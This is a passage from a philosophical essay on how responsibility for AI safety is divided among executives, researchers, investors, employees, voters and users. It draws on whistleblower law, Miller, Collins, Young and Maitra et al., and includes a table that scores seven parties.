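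The EU has broader rules on who may speak out and to whom. They can protect someone who goes to the press if she has already told the authorities and they failed to act in time, or if the public is in imminent danger. This is close to De George's view that going public should come last. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the European Commission's AI Office, but EU law would do little to stop her American employer from firing her.

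Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. Its most useful provision would protect employees who report a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to waive these protections. Because the danger would have to be specific, the bill would not help an employee who fears the race in general.

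Securities law also protects employees of listed companies, now including Anthropic's staff. An engineer who believes that her company has deceived investors about its safety tests can report this to the SEC. Her strongest protection might come from this law, which is meant to protect shareholders' money, but she should ask a lawyer about it. American labour law also protects many employees who act together over their own working conditions. A petition about a product's danger to strangers may not qualify, and managers are not covered.

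None of the American laws clearly covers what Korbak says OpenAI fired him for. SB 53 does not protect an employee simply for talking to METR, which is a private organisation and not a government authority. It would protect his warnings to his own managers if he had reasonable cause to think they concerned a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If he could show in court that those warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

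Legislators could close this gap by adding approved safety auditors to the list of people an employee may tell. Without waiting for them, a company can write down which outside organisations its researchers may talk to, what they may share, and who decides in doubtful cases. The three researchers asked OpenAI for such rules. On 9 October, OpenAI promised new contracts with outside assessors in its reply, but did not set out what staff may tell the assessors.

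## How should the burden be divided among all of them?

Making AI safer takes money, time and sometimes the sacrifice of a career, and the people who could contribute have very different connections to the danger. Suppose a climber injures his leg and needs help getting down a mountain. If the injury is serious, Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, thinks the strongest teammate should perhaps go with him, in case he needs carrying. If it is slight, his closest friend may be a better choice. If a teammate caused the injury, she may owe him the help.

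Collins takes this approach from the political philosopher David Miller, who lists six connections that can make someone responsible for fixing a bad situation. In the benefits case, these connections point to several different parties.

| Connection | Who has it in the benefits case |
|---|---|
| Causing the harm | The engineer, whose tests missed the fault |
| Having made the choice that led to it, even blamelessly | The government, which chose to use the agent |
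| Being to blame | The executives who hid the test results |
| Benefiting | Shareholders, if cheap testing raised the share price |
| Being able to help | The state, which can restore the payments |
| Belonging to the same community | The claimants' fellow citizens |

Miller says that "there is no algorithm" for weighing these connections and that we have to rely on our intuitions (quoted in Brooks, *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*). In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks objects that Miller's theory could leave states that are to blame for suffering abroad with no duty to remedy it. The executives could escape responsibility in the same way if the state were given the whole burden because it can restore the payments fastest. It would be better for the state to pay at once, because the claimants cannot wait, and recover the money from the company later.

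Collins has a more exact method for dividing what a group owes. Suppose five teenagers are carrying a bookcase downstairs when one of them, Tim, stops watching his feet and loses his grip. The bookcase breaks a passing child's foot. All five should lift it off, each as hard as they can, but they should not all pay the same share of the medical bill. Collins would first divide the bill among the reasons the group owes it, giving stronger reasons larger shares. The members to whom a reason applies then pay its share. If the bill is $900, wrongdoing matters twice as much as ability to pay, and all five have the same savings, Tim alone owes the $600 for wrongdoing and all five split the remaining $300 equally. Tim therefore pays $660 and the others pay $60 each.

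This works for the bookcase because everyone knows who dropped it. In *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, Iwaki (2024) says it is next to impossible to work out how much each person contributes to or benefits from the global economic system. Finding out what each person could do to help is much easier. But if only capacity counted, a university that had never built an AI model would owe as much as an equally rich company that builds them. The most powerful people would also gain more say over AI, since carrying out a responsibility requires some influence over the matter.

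In one respect, contribution is a better guide for AI than for climate change. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, doubts that countries should pay for all their past emissions, partly because most of the people who produced the older emissions are dead. Nearly all the people who built today's AI models are alive, and many still run the companies. However, most of the harm that people fear from AI has not happened yet, so "contribution" here has to mean adding to a risk.

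### Seven parties, scored

Suppose a company is racing towards superintelligence and taking a risk it has no right to take. Each party is scored below from 0 to 5 on each of Young's four considerations and on how much it adds to the danger. Interest means what a party would gain from a safer approach, minus what it would lose.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability | Total of these four | Contribution |
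|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Senior researcher | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Large fund | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Support employee | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Voter | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Daily user | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Index saver | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

All these scores are judgements. The researcher gets 4 for collective ability because the company would struggle to replace a whole team like hers. But OpenAI lost much of its superalignment team and carried on, so someone else might give her 2, which would put her below the fund. The fund gets only 2 for power because founders often control the votes.

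Still, the chief executive and the researcher rank highest and the index saver ranks lowest, whether we use Young's considerations or contribution. Under Young's considerations, changing any single score by two points would leave the chief executive, the researcher and the fund above the other four.

The order of the support employee and the voter is less certain. The employee contributes more, but the voter has a higher total because she has more to gain from safety and no job at stake. Without interest, the employee leads by 6 points to 5. There is good reason to leave interest out, since Young used it to argue that victims should help lead a reform, not that they should sacrifice the most for it. The interest column therefore helps show who deserves a say, and its order is nearly the reverse of the power column's. A fair arrangement would give voters and savers more influence before asking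 more of them.

The scores also cannot be used to divide a bill. If we applied Collins's method to the table and weighted contribution twice as heavily as power, the chief executive would owe 35 per cent and the support employee 11 per cent. A receptionist should not owe a third as much as the person who runs the company. The error arises because the scale compresses enormous differences into five points. A user who pays $20 a month provides about one part in 400 million of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet her contribution score is a fifth of the chief executive's.

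One person can also appear in several rows. The nurse votes, saves through an index fund and may well use a chatbot every day. She doesn't owe a separate campaign for each role, and she will probably achieve the most as a voter.

### What excuses people, and how much is too much

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not at fault for it. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes Anne, a lifeguard who left her training for ten minutes to smoke, although she knew she might miss something important, and missed the special method for resuscitating infants. Later she pulled a drowning infant from a pool and used the standard method, and the infant died when the special method would have saved the child.

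Anne didn't know what she was doing wrong, but she had knowingly risked being ignorant in a job where lives depended on what she knew. A fund manager who buys a billion dollars of shares in an AI company without opening the prospectus is in much the same position. The index saver isn't, because she pays someone else to read such documents. Her ignorance excuses what she has done so far, but once she learns about the danger, she may have a duty to help reduce it.

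Dependence on a wage or a visa is a different kind of excuse, because the person knows what she ought to do but could lose her income or her right to stay in the country by doing it. Collins suggests that personal sacrifice may weaken some duties more than others. A duty that comes only from being able to help may lapse when helping requires a large sacrifice, while a duty to repair one's own wrong can survive a much larger one. Suppose a support employee and a senior researcher would both have to leave the country if they lost their jobs. The employee may reasonably decline to organise a petition, but if the researcher signed a false safety report, she still has to correct it.

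Fear of reprisal usually excuses someone from one way of acting, so it is worth looking for a safer one. An engineer who would lose her job for talking to a newspaper may be able to report anonymously to a regulator. If that is too dangerous, she could tell a former colleague who no longer needs the company's approval. Other people can also make speaking out less risky. Wealthy colleagues can pay for a legal fund, and a government can let foreign workers stay in the country for several months after they resign. If society needs these employees to speak, it has some duty to make the risks bearable.

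Even someone with no excuse has limited time. The nurse may be implicated in sweatshops, climate change, expensive housing and several other injustices besides AI. If there are ten in all, and she can reasonably give them a total of 100 hours a year, splitting her time equally would leave her barely enough to learn the facts about each. She would do better to choose one or two, as Young's appeal to discretion allows, and do a little for the others when it is easy, such as voting or signing a petition.

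She has less freedom to choose when few other people can help. If she were the only person who knew that the benefits agent was cutting off her patients' payments, being busy with housing would not justify leaving the problem to somebody else. This freedom also does not cover wrongs that people commit themselves, so a chief executive cannot make up for a reckless release by campaigning against sweatshops.

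### When others do not do their share

Some people with no excuse will still do nothing. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska survey philosophers' attempts to work out what morality requires given such failures. Suppose ten researchers each owe $100 to a legal fund, which needs $1,000 to defend a colleague who lost her job for reporting a danger. If four of them refuse to pay, must the other six give another $67 each?

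According to *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008), the philosopher Liam Murphy would say no, because people owe only what they would have owed if everyone had complied, and it would be unfair to make them suffer for other people's failings. *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* replies that those in need should not have to suffer for other people's failings either, and their suffering is much worse. This reply is convincing when the extra burden is as small as $67. The six do have a complaint, but it is against the four who refused. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* argues that people treat contributors unfairly if they culpably ignore a reason to act and leave others with more to do. The colleague who lost her job has not treated anyone unfairly, so she should not have to pay for the dispute.

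Miller is closer to Murphy. He imagines that countries agree on fair emissions cuts and some then fail to make theirs. He thinks the others must still make their full cuts. If they cut only as much as the average country, the average cut would shrink, and their own excess emissions would harm people. But he thinks they do not usually have to make up for the defaulters, because that would be unfair and would encourage the defaulters to do even less. He allows a possible exception if the world is close to a tipping point and disaster would otherwise follow.

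Miller's worry about encouraging defaulters is serious when governments or companies watch one another. It matters less for the legal fund, since few people would refuse to pay $100 just to make their colleagues pay $67 more.

Sometimes people who do their share cannot make up for those who don't. If it would take 300 engineers refusing to train a model to stop the work, and only 100 are willing, those 100 cannot refuse on behalf of anyone else, so they can only try to persuade 200 more.

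Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, discusses people who can avert a harm together and whose shared responsibility can be divided fairly. AI companies have not agreed on any such division, so a company can always say that it is already doing its share. Miller's lecture on climate change suggests one way to set the shares. He would ask every society above the poverty line to bear the same cost per person, measured in lost economic growth. Societies would cut their emissions by different amounts, because some can do so more cheaply than others.

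If AI companies adopted a similar rule, each would give up the same proportion of its expected growth. A company that had skimped on safety tests would have to make more changes than a careful rival, which would already have made the cheap ones. This seems fairer than asking every company to delay its next model by three months, which might ruin one and hardly affect another. But someone independent would have to estimate the costs, and the companies would have good reason to exaggerate them.

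Miller thinks a country may sometimes use its own compliance to bargain, by making part of its cut, waiting for another country to respond, and then cutting further. If the tactic fails, it must still make the full cut. A careful AI company could likewise delay one release and offer a longer delay if its rivals followed. But Miller's demand for full compliance is harder to apply to the company, because each country's cut does some good by itself, while one company's pause may do very little if its rivals don't pause too.

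All this makes it more urgent to create an organisation that can set the shares and check that everyone keeps to them. Miller thinks this would not take a world government, because countries will mostly comply with an agreement they consider fair if someone monitors it and they can see others complying. Those that do not comply could perhaps face trade penalties. Iwaki would like a global democratic forum where the people affected could discuss how to divide the work. Such a forum might take decades to build, which may be too slow for AI, but national regulators could start by sharing test results.

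In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown argues that everyone's responsibility for justice includes taking part in global civil society. Similarly, Held argues that bystanders can be at fault for failing to organise. But starting an organisation takes far more work than joining one, so the duty to start one should fall first on those who already have contacts, money and time. A large fund can bring other investors together, and senior researchers can do the same with colleagues at rival companies. Most voters do enough if they join or support an existing group.

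### Does sharing responsibility let the powerful escape?

Many Taylor Swift fans were angry with her when they suspected she had used AI in a music video. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) presents this as part of a wider habit of treating AI use as a personal failing. Nearly half of American workers report hiding their AI use to avoid judgement. After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that politeness to chatbots wastes money and computing power, some people urged users to stop saying thank you.

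Maitra and colleagues think this helps the companies. One study found that AI assistants misrepresented the news 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI responds to such errors with a small notice telling users to check important information. Users then have to catch mistakes that the company built the product to state with confidence. Public attention is also limited, so the more people argue about one another's habits, the less they talk about laws and product design. As an example of a better approach, Maitra and colleagues cite Matej Cíbik, who thinks the campaign against slavery did well to speak of abolishing slavery rather than freeing slaves, because this directed attention to the law instead of to individual slave owners.

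On this view, a table that gives the daily user any score could do harm, because a company could point to her row and say that everyone is responsible.

On Young's theory, blaming one party does not clear the others, so a user's share of responsibility does not reduce the chief executive's. More importantly, a forward-looking duty can include holding the powerful to account. McKeown asks how ordinary people with very little power can press powerful agents who are morally responsible for an injustice, and applying this pressure may be the main thing most users owe. They can complain to regulators, support lawsuits and vote for people who will write stricter rules. Young also notes the common argument that enforcing labour standards frees decent employers from the fear that less scrupulous ones will undersell them. The same argument applies to a careful AI company whose rivals skip safety tests.

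This shows that shared responsibility need not protect the powerful, but people may still misuse the idea. If Maitra and colleagues are right about attention, even a sound argument about users' duties may crowd out a more useful discussion of companies' duties. So it matters which duties people emphasise. A notice telling users to check every answer reduces what the company has to answer for, whereas a public register where users could report serious errors would increase it.

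Maitra and colleagues accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from an AI. Those lawyers had a professional duty to check their sources and could easily have done so. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no comparable duty and does nothing wrong by thanking it.
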